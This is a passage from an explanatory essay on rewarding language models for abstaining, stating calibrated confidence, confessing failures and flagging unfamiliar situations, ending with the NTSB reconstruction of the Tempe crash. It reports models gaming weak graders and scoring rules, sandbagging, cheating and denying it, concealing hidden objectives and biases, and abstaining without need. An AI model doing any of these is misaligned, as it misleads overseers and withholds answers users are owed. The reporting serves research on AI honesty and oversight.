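The trained DeepSeek model also failed to answer 7.6% of the complete questions, while the original answered them all. If 5% of users' questions lacked essential information, only about 38% of the trained model's abstentions would be justified. Gu and colleagues argue that some unnecessary refusals are worth accepting in fields such as medicine, where an unsupported answer can do more harm.

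### A reward for stopping, and a reason to stay silent

Tsvilodub and colleagues reward models for stopping soon after they notice that information is missing:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correctness − 0.5 × share of the reasoning after the first mention of missing information

Correctness is 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model writes 40 sentences about an unanswerable question, notes in the 10th that information is missing, and abstains. Three-quarters of its reasoning came after that sentence, so it loses half of 0.75 and scores 1 − 0.375, or 0.625. If it had stopped after 12 sentences, it would have scored about 0.92.

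With this reward, abstention on unanswerable questions rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points across four small models (this figure is from the paper's results section; the abstract gives 14.7%). Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. A simple length penalty shortened the reasoning more but lowered accuracy by 9 points. On a separate set of questions, Tsvilodub and colleagues compared their method with the probe of Liu and colleagues, using one model and a prompt that already included an instruction to stop when information was missing. The probe didn't improve abstention, and with it the model wrongly abstained on 33% of answerable questions, compared with 18% for the trained model.

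However, if a model is going to answer anyway, the formula can reward it for not mentioning that information is missing, which a human reader would want to know. If the model in the example mentions the problem in the 10th sentence but still invents an answer, it scores 0.5 − 0.375, or 0.125. If it invents the same answer without mentioning the problem, it gets no penalty and scores 0.5. Tsvilodub and colleagues discuss a related loophole, in which a model could score higher by delaying the first mention. They found that the mention came at about the same point as before, or earlier. That is evidence against delays, but it doesn't rule out that models mentioned missing information less often.

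### Checking what the models learned to flag

A bare "I don't know" could mean that a model found a flaw in the question or that it was merely unsure of the answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model that learns to abstain according to a reward stated in the prompt. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.6, the model should abstain whenever its chance of being right is below 60%. It would then give the same reply to a hard question and to a meaningless one. Other researchers have rewarded models for stating their confidence accurately, but this has the same limitation if the confidence refers only to the answer.

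Asking a model for a reason makes its flag easier to check. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a model with only 3 billion parameters learned to abstain and then explain what made the question unanswerable, and that it matched or beat much larger models without this training. Liu and colleagues also graded reasons. With their method, the strongest model abstained on 78.2% of the unanswerable problems and gave the right reason for 69.0%, so more than one abstention in ten had a wrong or missing reason. Training a model to explain what is wrong with a question is a narrower task than training it to confess its own failures, because a grader can look for the flaw in the question itself.

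For AbstentionBench questions, Gu et al. and Tsvilodub et al. told the judging model whether abstention was the right response, which may have made it more likely to count a vague reply as an abstention. The effect was probably small for Gu et al., whose judge agreed with human annotators on about 96% of 300 replies.

Most of the training also used questions with a missing fact. Tsvilodub and colleagues reported separate results for questions that were subjective or had false premises, which together made up 17% of their AbstentionBench test. The original models abstained on 46% of the unanswerable questions in this group, compared with 69% of the other unanswerable questions. The reward for stopping raised the 46% to 61%. Rewarding correctness alone raised it to 73% but lowered accuracy on the group's answerable questions from 64% to 56%. The training data included both categories, so these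 gains don't show that a model would recognize a kind of flaw that was absent from its training data.

All of these rewards depend on someone knowing which questions are flawed. Researchers can easily make labeled examples of missing facts by deleting numbers from math problems. Labeling is harder when the labeler shares the mistaken concept behind a question. An examiner in 1750 would have labeled the question about phlogiston as complete, and the task reward of Gu and colleagues would then have deducted a point from any model that declined to answer it.

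## Rewarding a model for stating its confidence accurately

The reward of Gu and colleagues makes a model choose between answering and abstaining. A model can express doubt more precisely by giving an answer and the probability that it is right, such as 60%. Anyone with an answer key can check these probabilities over many questions. If the model is well calibrated, about 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence will be right. Researchers know more about how to reward stated confidence than any other expression of doubt, and they have proofs about what the rewards encourage.

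### A reward that favors the true probability

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge and a bad guess costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for inaccurate confidence. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about the question, answers it, discusses what might be wrong with the answer, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is:

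reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the model's stated confidence, q, and correctness, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is a proper scoring rule, so the average penalty is smallest when q is the true probability of being right.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 0.6, it earns 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 when it is right and loses 0.6² = 0.36 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.36. If it states 1, it earns 1 or loses 1, for an average of only 0.20. Excessive modesty costs just as much, since stating 0.2 also earns 0.20 on average. For an answer with probability p of being right, the general formula is:

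average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when q equals p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. The remaining term, p², is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model also gains by choosing that answer. Damani and colleagues prove that their reward has both properties.

### When it pays to be wrong

A model can be perfectly calibrated but useless if it gives answers that are certain to be wrong and states a confidence of 0. Under RLCR, this strategy gets a reward of zero, so an honest attempt with any chance of success does better. With some other proper scoring rules, the useless strategy gets a higher reward than the honest attempt.

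The best-known alternative is the logarithmic score, which adds ln q to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) to the reward for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. Both terms are zero or negative, and the penalty grows without limit as q approaches 1 for a wrong answer or 0 for a right one. Suppose a right answer still earns one point. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with a confidence of 0.5, then earns 0.5 + ln 0.5 on average, or about −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns ln 1, which is 0, so the model gets a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose.

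Damani and colleagues produced this behavior in a toy task. A model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. With the Brier penalty, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly. With the logarithmic penalty, it gave the invalid answer almost every time, which made it perfectly calibrated but gave it zero accuracy.

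The same penalty did much less harm on HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR, and Damani and colleagues saw no sign of deliberately wrong answers. Models don't always learn to exploit an incentive to cheat. But when they took a model that already answered well and trained it on the Brier score alone, with no reward for being right, its accuracy fell to zero and it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

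### Scoring an answer that is already fixed

Even the logarithmic score is safe to use if the model can't change its answer to improve its score. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer first and then state its confidence in a separate step. Training treats the answer as a fixed input and adjusts only how the model produces its stated confidence.

If an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the model scores −0.69 on average when it states a confidence of 0.5 and −1.20 when it states 0.9. It would score better with an answer that was certain to be wrong, but it has no opportunity to substitute one. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also keep the confidence used in the formula slightly above 0 and below 1, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

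However, this arrangement prevents the reward from improving the answers. Damani and colleagues tried a similar split with the Brier score, starting from a model they had already trained for correctness. The model's answers stayed as accurate as before, but its stated confidence was less accurate than with RLCR, which trains answers and confidence together.

### Results inside and outside the training domain

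Both groups measure calibration error by sorting answers into bands of similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. An error of 0.37 means the stated confidence differs from accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. They also report an AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

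A model can do well on one of these two measures and poorly on the other. A model that was right 70% of the time and always stated a confidence of 0.7 would have no calibration error, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because its confidence would not help anyone find the mistakes.

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question normally comes with two relevant paragraphs among several irrelevant ones. The researchers removed one relevant paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model had to judge whether it had enough evidence. They then tested it on ordinary HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets, including some on trivia, math and science.

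| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Its AUROC was 0.69, while the model trained only for correctness scored 0.50, meaning that model's confidence was no better than chance at identifying its mistakes. On other subjects, RLCR cut the calibration error by more than half compared with the correctness reward, but the error still averaged 21 points, which is large. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error outside the training domain is often high. When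 they sampled several answers to the same question from outside that domain, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

Most of the gain came from the reward rather than from asking the model to discuss its doubts. Prompting the correctness-trained model to do so lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even when Damani and colleagues told it to skip the discussion.

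The size of the improvement also depends on the model and the subject. With the newer Qwen3-8B, RLCR lowered the calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23. After RLCR training on math problems, the original model had a calibration error of 0.10 on math and 0.25 elsewhere, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 after training with the correctness reward.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on trivia questions. Its calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while its accuracy stayed at 63.1%. On medical exam questions, which it wasn't trained on, the error fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On common-sense questions, the error didn't improve (0.28 before training and 0.29 after), although the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

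A model can also be well calibrated on a new subject by accident. In the tests by Damani and colleagues, accuracy on the common-sense questions was about 90% with every method. The model trained only for correctness stated 85% to 100% confidence on everything, so it looked well calibrated on these questions.

### Which confidence rewards a model can exploit

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards encourage deliberately wrong answers. They consider any pair of formulas, one giving the reward for a right answer at each level of confidence and the other the reward for a wrong answer. A pair can't be exploited in this way if it meets two conditions:

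1. As confidence rises, the reward for a right answer rises and the reward for a wrong one falls, in a proportion that depends on the confidence. At 80%, a small increase in confidence must cost four times as much when the answer is wrong as it gains when the answer is right.
2. At a confidence close to 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The first condition makes the true probability the best one to state, and the second gives the model a reason to try to answer correctly. RLCR only just meets the second, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at a confidence of 0. If developers doubled its penalty, a right answer at that confidence would earn 1 − 2 = −1 and a wrong one would still earn 0. A model with a 25% chance of being right could then earn at most −0.125 on average by trying, but it could earn 0 by failing on purpose. Failing on purpose earns more when the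 chance of being right is below 50% with the doubled penalty, or below about 65% with the logarithmic one.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to abstention. In a quiz where a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3, answering scores better on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 75%. Other penalties give other thresholds. Any reward that meets the conditions is equivalent to a weighted average over such quizzes, plus fixed amounts, with the model answering in every quiz whose threshold is below its stated confidence. For RLCR, the weights are largest for quizzes with low thresholds. A user therefore learns more from a stated confidence of 0.6 than from an abstention, because the stated confidence implies a decision for every threshold.

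### Exploitation in practice

To test whether these incentives would change models' behavior, Tan and colleagues trained three small language models on math problems and HotpotQA questions. The table shows Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on questions after the researchers removed sources.

| Reward | Both relevant sources present | One removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
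| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with doubled penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on the easiest questions and by more than half on the hardest, as we would expect if the model gave up when it was unlikely to be right. In the last step of training, it gave the same company name in all eight attempts at one question, with a confidence of 60% or 70%, and answered "Unknown" or something similar in all eight attempts at another, with a confidence of 0. On a third question, it gave up six times and guessed twice. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could miss the loss on hard questions, because improvement on easy ones can hide it.

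On DeepMath, a collection of difficult math problems, both exploitable rewards reduced the same model's accuracy to almost zero. On BigMath, an easier collection, the doubled penalty had almost no effect, although the model solved only about a third of the hardest problems and so often had a reason to give up. Qwen 3 4B didn't exploit either reward on DeepMath, and Gemma 4 E2B didn't exploit the logarithmic one on HotpotQA. The theory identifies which rewards can be exploited, but it doesn't predict when a model will exploit them. Reducing the weight of the logarithmic penalty to about 0.19 removed the incentive to exploit it at every confidence the models could state, and the exploitation did not appear.

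Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good answers either. One of the safe rewards punishes overconfidence more than underconfidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a model loses about 0.13 on average by stating 0.9 and 0.05 by stating 0.5, whereas under RLCR it loses 0.04 in both cases. Qwen 2.5 solved 33% of the easier DeepMath problems when trained with this reward, compared with 53% when trained only for correctness. Tan and colleagues suggest that such rewards push a model toward low-confidence answers early in training, which leaves it fewer right answers to learn from.

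RLCR gives only a weak incentive to attempt hard questions. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.01 (0.1²), compared with 0.10 under the correctness reward. This may be why Qwen 3 still abstained on 25% of the HotpotQA questions without relevant sources after RLCR training, but on only 6% after training for correctness.

A model's stated confidence can also contradict its reasoning. In a few of Tan and colleagues' runs, including one with the RLCR reward, the average confidence stayed near 10% for hundreds of steps while accuracy improved. In one reply, the model explained that its answer came directly from one of the sources, then gave its confidence as 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. It had probably misread the scale as running from 0 to 10, and training had reinforced the mistake. The problem mostly disappeared when the researchers repeated the runs.

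### What the number leaves out

These rewards all depend on the chance that an answer will match the key, so they share a limitation with rewards for abstention. Even a perfectly calibrated model's stated confidence would be very low both for an obscure fact it doesn't know and for a nonsense question. Damani and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't distinguish between kinds of uncertainty.

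The same difficulty arises with the replies that Tan and colleagues count as exploitation. A user might welcome "Unknown" when the relevant sources are missing, but the grader marks it wrong because the key contains a name. That grading is partly justified, since the model trained for correctness answered 21% of these questions correctly without the sources. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should reply "not enough information" with full confidence or guess with confidence near 0. The first reply could earn a reward only if the key listed it as the right answer.

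*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR so that a model lists several candidate answers, each with its own confidence. If only one answer can be right, the confidences must add up to at most 1. A model that gives three candidates confidences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 leaves 0.2 for the possibility that none of them is right, whereas a classifier limited to cats and dogs can't leave any probability for anything else.

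On a set of medical cases, a model trained this way gave an average of 0.77 accepted diagnoses in a list of three, up from 0.65 when an RLCR model was sampled three times. The accuracy of the top diagnosis fell from 55% to 43%. The probability left over after the listed diagnoses would cover familiar diseases that the model didn't list as well as diseases it has no concept for, and the answer key contains only diagnoses that its makers knew.

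Like the task reward of Gu and colleagues, a confidence reward can discourage a model from objecting to a bad concept. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of matching the 1750 examiners' key on phlogiston. It would earn an average of 0.81 by answering and stating a confidence of 0.9. If it replied that phlogiston doesn't exist, it would be marked wrong, because the key uses the same failed concept as the question. The most it could then earn is 0, by stating zero confidence in its reply, even though the reply is true. Its calibration against the key would be excellent in both cases.

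A failed concept can affect the reward only if it makes the model's answers disagree with the answer key. This can happen when the key records what actually happened, such as the two planets' positions, rather than what experts believed. The Brier penalty would then push down the model's stated confidence, but a model that merely lacked data might state the same confidence.

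## Training models to report their own failures, and checking the reports

Most tasks that people give a language model have no answer key. A business plan or a change to a large program may fall short in ways that no developer has listed. The model that produced it sometimes has better information, for example that it skipped a test or guessed at a figure. Developers have begun training models to report such things afterward, hoping that an honest report can partly make up for the missing answer key.

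### A second output with its own reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which a model writes a second output, called a confession, whenever a system message asks for one. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to do this. The confession is about the answer the model has just given, and it contains:

- a list of the instructions, constraints and objectives, stated or implied, that the answer should have satisfied
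- an analysis of whether the answer satisfied each one
- any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgment calls

A separate model grades the confession on completeness, accuracy and how well it covers the uncertainties. This grade is used to train only the confession. The main answer has its own reward for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the confession does not affect that reward. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line, except that a model that cheated keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for turning itself in. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI used a quarter of the training episodes for confessions.

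In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model has trouble counting, so it writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which might satisfy a careless grader. In its confession, the model lists the word counts as an objective, marks that objective as not met, and writes that the first sentence doesn't seem to have 12 words.

Rewarding the confession separately from the answer removes a conflict that affects rewards for abstention and confidence. Under those rewards, a model graded by examiners from 1750 loses points for saying that phlogiston doesn't exist. A model that also writes a confession could give the figure the examiners expect, earn the reward for that answer, and then report that the concept looks doubtful. Whether the report earned a reward would depend on who graded it.

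### How often the model confessed

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behavior, such as hallucinating, cheating or ignoring instructions. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations it failed to confess must be higher. If the model had misbehaved in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 11% of its violations.

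The average also hides differences between tests. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model confessed at least half the time when it misbehaved in 11 of 12 evaluations, so in one it confessed less than half the time. The article also gives combined figures for five tests of hallucination, which add up to 95.3% of cases:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
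|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model failed to confess in about 7% of the answers where it hallucinated, and falsely confessed in about 21% of the answers where it didn't. About 78% of its confessions were right, but only because hallucinations were so common in these tests. If just 1 answer in 100 contained a hallucination and the two error rates stayed the same, about 4% of the confessions would be right.

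### A grader that the model learned to fool

The letter-writing task comes from an experiment in which OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to grade both outputs. The grader was bad at counting words. During training, the model learned to exploit this with false labels such as "(12)", and the grader caught fewer and fewer wrong answers. The grader was just as easy to fool about confessions, but the confessions became more accurate. Eventually the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had missed the word counts.

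Barak and colleagues think this happened because honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader with a fake solution, so it earns more reward on average by cheating. A lie in the confession might also fool the grader half the time. But the model can instead show how it cheated, and a grader can check one specific admission much more easily than it can search a whole program for faults. If the grader accepted truthful confessions 90% of the time, the model would earn an average confession reward of 0.9 by telling the truth and 0.5 by lying.

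The method therefore doesn't need an answer key, and developers can use it on ordinary training tasks. Barak and colleagues see this as an advantage over special tests of honesty, because the model doesn't learn to be candid only in situations that resemble such tests. But their explanation assumes that the model knows what it did and that the grader can verify it once the model points it out. Both assumptions hold for a miscounted sentence, but when a model's concepts have failed, it may not know that anything is wrong, and the grader may have no way to check.

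### Doubts about what the training improved

Critics have questioned whether the training made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before it. When OpenAI's researchers examined the wrong confessions from that earlier model, they found no cases of deliberate omission, so there may have been little dishonesty to remove. The training may instead have made the model more thorough, or quicker to say that something went wrong.

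Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name a specific objective that the behavior violated, and less likely to say it was unsure whether the behavior had occurred. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. Both results are consistent with the critics' explanation.

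A small independent study also suggests that thoroughness matters. In models without confession training, most wrong confessions about word counts disappeared when the prompt made the models number every word first. More careful checking would be useful for ontology failures too, since it gives a model more chances to find that something doesn't fit.

The trained model did worse on a test for sandbagging, which means performing badly on purpose. In this test, the model was told that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. It often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't say that it was trying to keep its score down to avoid this. A model may therefore be able to report what it did without reporting why. This matters for flagging ontology failure, because such a flag is partly a claim about why an answer went wrong.

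Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. So models do show dishonesty for this kind of training to correct, even if OpenAI's tests contained little of it.

The incentive to be honest also weakens when the grader is unlikely to discover a failure. Suppose the grader has a 0.1% chance of detecting some subtle tampering without a confession, and a 5% chance of misreading an honest confession and marking it wrong. A report that lists a few minor faults but omits the tampering is then accepted 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for a confession, so the model does better by omitting it. OpenAI's researchers have said that they are working on stronger graders and a heavy penalty for omissions. In this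 example, the penalty would have to be more than 49 times the reward for an accepted report to make confessing the better choice.

ARC's vault example has the same difficulty. A reporter that predicts what people will believe about the diamond gets as much reward as one that reports the truth, unless people sometimes find out that they were wrong.

### Failures that the model has not noticed

According to OpenAI, almost all of the missed violations came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realized it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about deception, but it severely limits the use of confessions for detecting ontology failure. A model can't confess a mistake it hasn't noticed, and a model that mistakes an airplane for a cat may not notice.

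OpenAI also tested confessions on rule-breaking, so the 4.4% figure doesn't indicate how often a model would report that its concepts didn't fit the situation.

The format of a confession may even make such a report less likely. A model trained only on books from 1750 might list its objectives for the phlogiston question as giving a quantity and using a suitable unit. It could then truthfully report that it had met both. The model could flag the problem in the part of the confession about uncertainties, but only if it already suspected that something was wrong with the concept.

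Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions may miss "unknown-unknowns", because a model that answers honestly about one problem may not mention others that nobody thought to ask about. They expect a model's chain of thought to reveal these better. In their tests, a monitoring model often did worse with confessions than with chains of thought, though some of the tests measured whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, which confessions weren't designed to reveal. However, confessions work even when the model writes no chain of thought.

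Developers could also use the confession to ask the model whether the available concepts fit the situation. They would then need a way to train the model to answer that question.

### Training on one kind of failure and testing on another

Real ontology failures are hard to collect, so developers might hope that a model trained to admit ordinary mistakes will also report unfamiliar ones. Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, found that honesty can carry over to a very different task. They trained a model on 770 examples to admit factual errors, then gave it a hidden objective in its instructions and questioned it. The F1 score for detection, which combines the share of hidden objectives found with the share of detections that were right, was 0.98 for the trained model and 0 for the original, which lied. The trained model also revealed 28% to 100% of the objective's details.

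*Spilling the Beans* reports that the method still worked when the model had instructions to keep the objective secret. But those instructions also contained the objective, so the model only had to reveal information it already had. Reporting an ontology failure would be harder, because the model would first have to discover the failure.

The method can also make models less accurate, a serious side effect that Chaurasia, Tan and Li investigated in spring 2026. Its training examples contain wrong answers that the model would not have given by itself. Learning from them raised GPT-4.1's error rate from 9% to 48% on factual questions chosen because the original model could answer them. When the researchers used the model's own mistakes as examples instead, the error rate was 11%.

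But the model trained on its own mistakes was less honest in new situations. In one test, each model had instructions to argue for a given answer and conceal any mistake. The model trained on outside mistakes confessed to wrong answers 48 percentage points more often than it falsely confessed to right ones. For the model trained on its own mistakes, the difference was only 5 points, about the same as for the original model. Without those instructions, all three confessed reliably, so a simple honesty test would not have revealed the problem.

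Chaurasia and colleagues could not explain the difference. One possibility was that the model believed its own mistakes, so training on them didn't teach it to admit anything it knew to be false. But training on mistakes the model made often had nearly the same results as training on mistakes it made rarely. The study used only one model, and mostly one training run for each variant.

### What a reward for flags would encourage

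A developer who wants flags for ontology failures could reward them directly, with a larger penalty for missing a failure than for a false alarm:

| | Model flags | Model stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Situation is novel | +1 | −3 |
| Situation is familiar | −1 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the situation is novel, given everything the model can observe. The average rewards are:

flagging = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

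staying silent = −3p

Flagging pays when 2p − 1 is greater than −3p, which means when p is above 20%. At a probability of 10%, the model loses 0.8 on average by flagging and 0.3 by staying silent. At 30%, it loses 0.4 by flagging and 0.9 by staying silent. More generally:

threshold = false-alarm penalty / (reward for a true flag + false-alarm penalty + penalty for a miss)

Raising the penalty for a miss from 3 to 8 would lower the threshold to 10%.

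Novel situations are rare, so a developer would probably include extra ones in training, which can distort the threshold for raising a flag. If half of the training situations are novel, the model learns how much evidence makes a situation 20% likely to be novel at that rate. If only 1 situation in 1,000 is novel in real use, the same evidence implies a probability of about 1 in 4,000, so a model that didn't adjust would raise far too many flags.

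The calculation also assumes that the grader can tell true flags from false ones. Suppose instead that the grader accepts any flag with a convincing explanation, and that 70% of the model's explanations are convincing, whether or not the situation is novel. Each flag then earns 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4, on average. Staying silent never earns more than 0, so the model does best by flagging every situation, however unlikely it is to be novel. The model can also increase its reward by writing more convincing explanations, even if its flags are no more accurate.

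A grader that can partly distinguish true flags from false ones may not be good enough either. If it accepts 90% of true flags and 60% of false ones, a false flag still receives an average reward of 0.2. With these rewards, the grader has to reject more than half of the false flags before the model has any reason to stay silent in a familiar situation. Below that threshold, the reward encourages false flags, much as the confidence rewards encouraged deliberate failure.

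The weak-grader experiment may not be a good guide to ontology failure. A grader that can't count reliably can still check a sentence once the model reports that the sentence has the wrong number of words. But if a model reports that none of its concepts fits an object, the grader may have nothing comparable to check, especially if it has the same concepts.

ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions may become less effective if developers use them to train away bad behavior. Flags could have a similar problem. If a person took over the task because of a flag and the model lost its reward for finishing, training would discourage flagging even when p was high. OpenAI's separation of the two rewards would help, provided the flag didn't affect the main reward in some other way.

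### Planted failures

Researchers can test whether a model's flags are true by creating failures themselves and checking whether the model reports them. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to exploit invented biases in its reward and to deny doing so. One such bias favored responses that gave countries' populations in parentheses. The researchers added a set of weights and switched them on only after the model had answered, to make it review its answer for problems. Training these weights couldn't change the main answers, because the weights were off while the model wrote them.

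The best version flagged 96.6% of the responses that showed a planted bias and cleared 95.3% of the others. Before this training, the model never admitted to exploiting a bias. An ordinary Llama model that reviewed the same responses flagged 46.1%, a rough measure of how much a reader could detect from the text alone. The difference is good evidence that the trained reviewer used information inside the model. But half of the test responses showed a planted bias. If only 1% did, about 17% of the flags would be correct at the same error rates.

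Dietz and colleagues tried to choose training examples in which the model had misbehaved and was aware of it. They warn that training on mistakes the model didn't make could teach it misleading patterns instead of honest reporting. Chaurasia and colleagues, however, found that training on such mistakes produced honesty that generalized better. The two methods differ too much to settle the question. For ontology failures, requiring awareness would also exclude the cases in which a model most needs help.

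Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes experiments that inject "thoughts" directly into language models to study whether they can introspect. Because the researchers know what they injected, they can compare it with what the model reports.

But people can plant only failures they can imagine. A model may learn to recognize those and miss others, much as classifiers with an added "other" category missed inputs that belonged there but didn't resemble their training examples. Developers could get closer to a real ontology failure by training a model only on text from before 1750 and asking it about phlogiston, though this would still test it on a mistake people have already corrected.

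### Novelty hidden by separate evaluators

A test provides better evidence when separate evaluators design it and keep it hidden from the developers, as in SAIL-ON, than when the developers design it themselves. But evaluators usually share most of their concepts with the developers, so both groups may overlook failures outside those concepts. Developers can also train on a novelty once the evaluators publish it, so the next test needs a new one.

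Hidden tests can also count correct flags as mistakes. The answer key lists only the changes the evaluators made, but a system may encounter other things that its concepts don't cover. The MiniGrid agent that flagged its first view of a door from behind was marked wrong because the planned change was to the goal. Someone would have to examine the apparent false alarms one by one to find such cases.

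### Later outcomes

Later events can help show whether a flag was right, without relying on anyone's opinion at the time. If a medical classifier flags a scan and doctors later identify a new disease, the flag was probably right. Such evidence can reveal failures that nobody planned, including some that developers and graders would have missed.

It can take years, though, and some failures never cause visible harm. Acting on a flag can also remove the evidence. If a car stops for an unfamiliar object, nobody learns whether it would have crashed otherwise.

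Missed failures are especially hard to count. A hospital that follows up only flagged scans will discover its false alarms but not its misses. Checking a random sample of unflagged scans helps, but the sample may need to be very large. If 1 scan in 1,000 is novel and the detector catches 90% of these with a false-alarm rate of 5%, only about 1 unflagged scan in 9,500 is a miss. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged scans would have about a 10% chance of including any misses.

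### Agreement with an independent measurement

Researchers can also compare a model's report with a measurement of what happens inside it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models learned certain preferences and then had to report them in a separate conversation. They began to report their preferences accurately much later in training than they began to act on them. At one stage, the model scored 0.92 on its decisions and 0.83 on the accuracy of its reports, even though it had not been explicitly trained to report on itself.

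The paper also proposes testing whether the same internal mechanism produces both the behavior and the report. A shared mechanism is stronger evidence than mere agreement between the two, because a model could describe itself correctly by guessing what a typical model would prefer. A similar test for ontology failure might check whether a flag depends on the same internal signals as a failed prediction.

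A measurement can miss the same failures as the report if both depend on the same representation. If a network represents dogs with the same features as cats, neither a report nor a probe based on those features will reveal that the dogs are new. A separate sensor or a differently trained model would be more independent, although it could have gaps of its own. If the report and the measurement disagree, researchers need other evidence to decide which is wrong. Using the measurement as a reward also makes it less independent. *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that training a model against a detector of its internal states can produce either honesty or concealment.

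## Accidents and recalls: what deployed vehicles show

Systems in public use encounter situations that no experimenter planned, and some of the best records of these come from self-driving vehicles. An accident report can show that a kind of failure happens and how it unfolds step by step, but not how often it happens, because the report doesn't include the trips on which the same software handled a similar situation well. It also can't show that a detector would have helped overall, since that also depends on how many false alarms the detector would have raised on those trips.

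### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, driving itself at about 45 mph, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk where she was crossing. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the software had computed.

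The software labeled every object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The label affected where it expected the object to go:

- A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would usually travel along that lane.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no expected goal. The software could still predict a crossing from the person's measured speed, but only while it kept labeling the person a pedestrian.
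- An "other" object would stay where it was, so the software ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

The software also used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but it discarded them whenever the label changed.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
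| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
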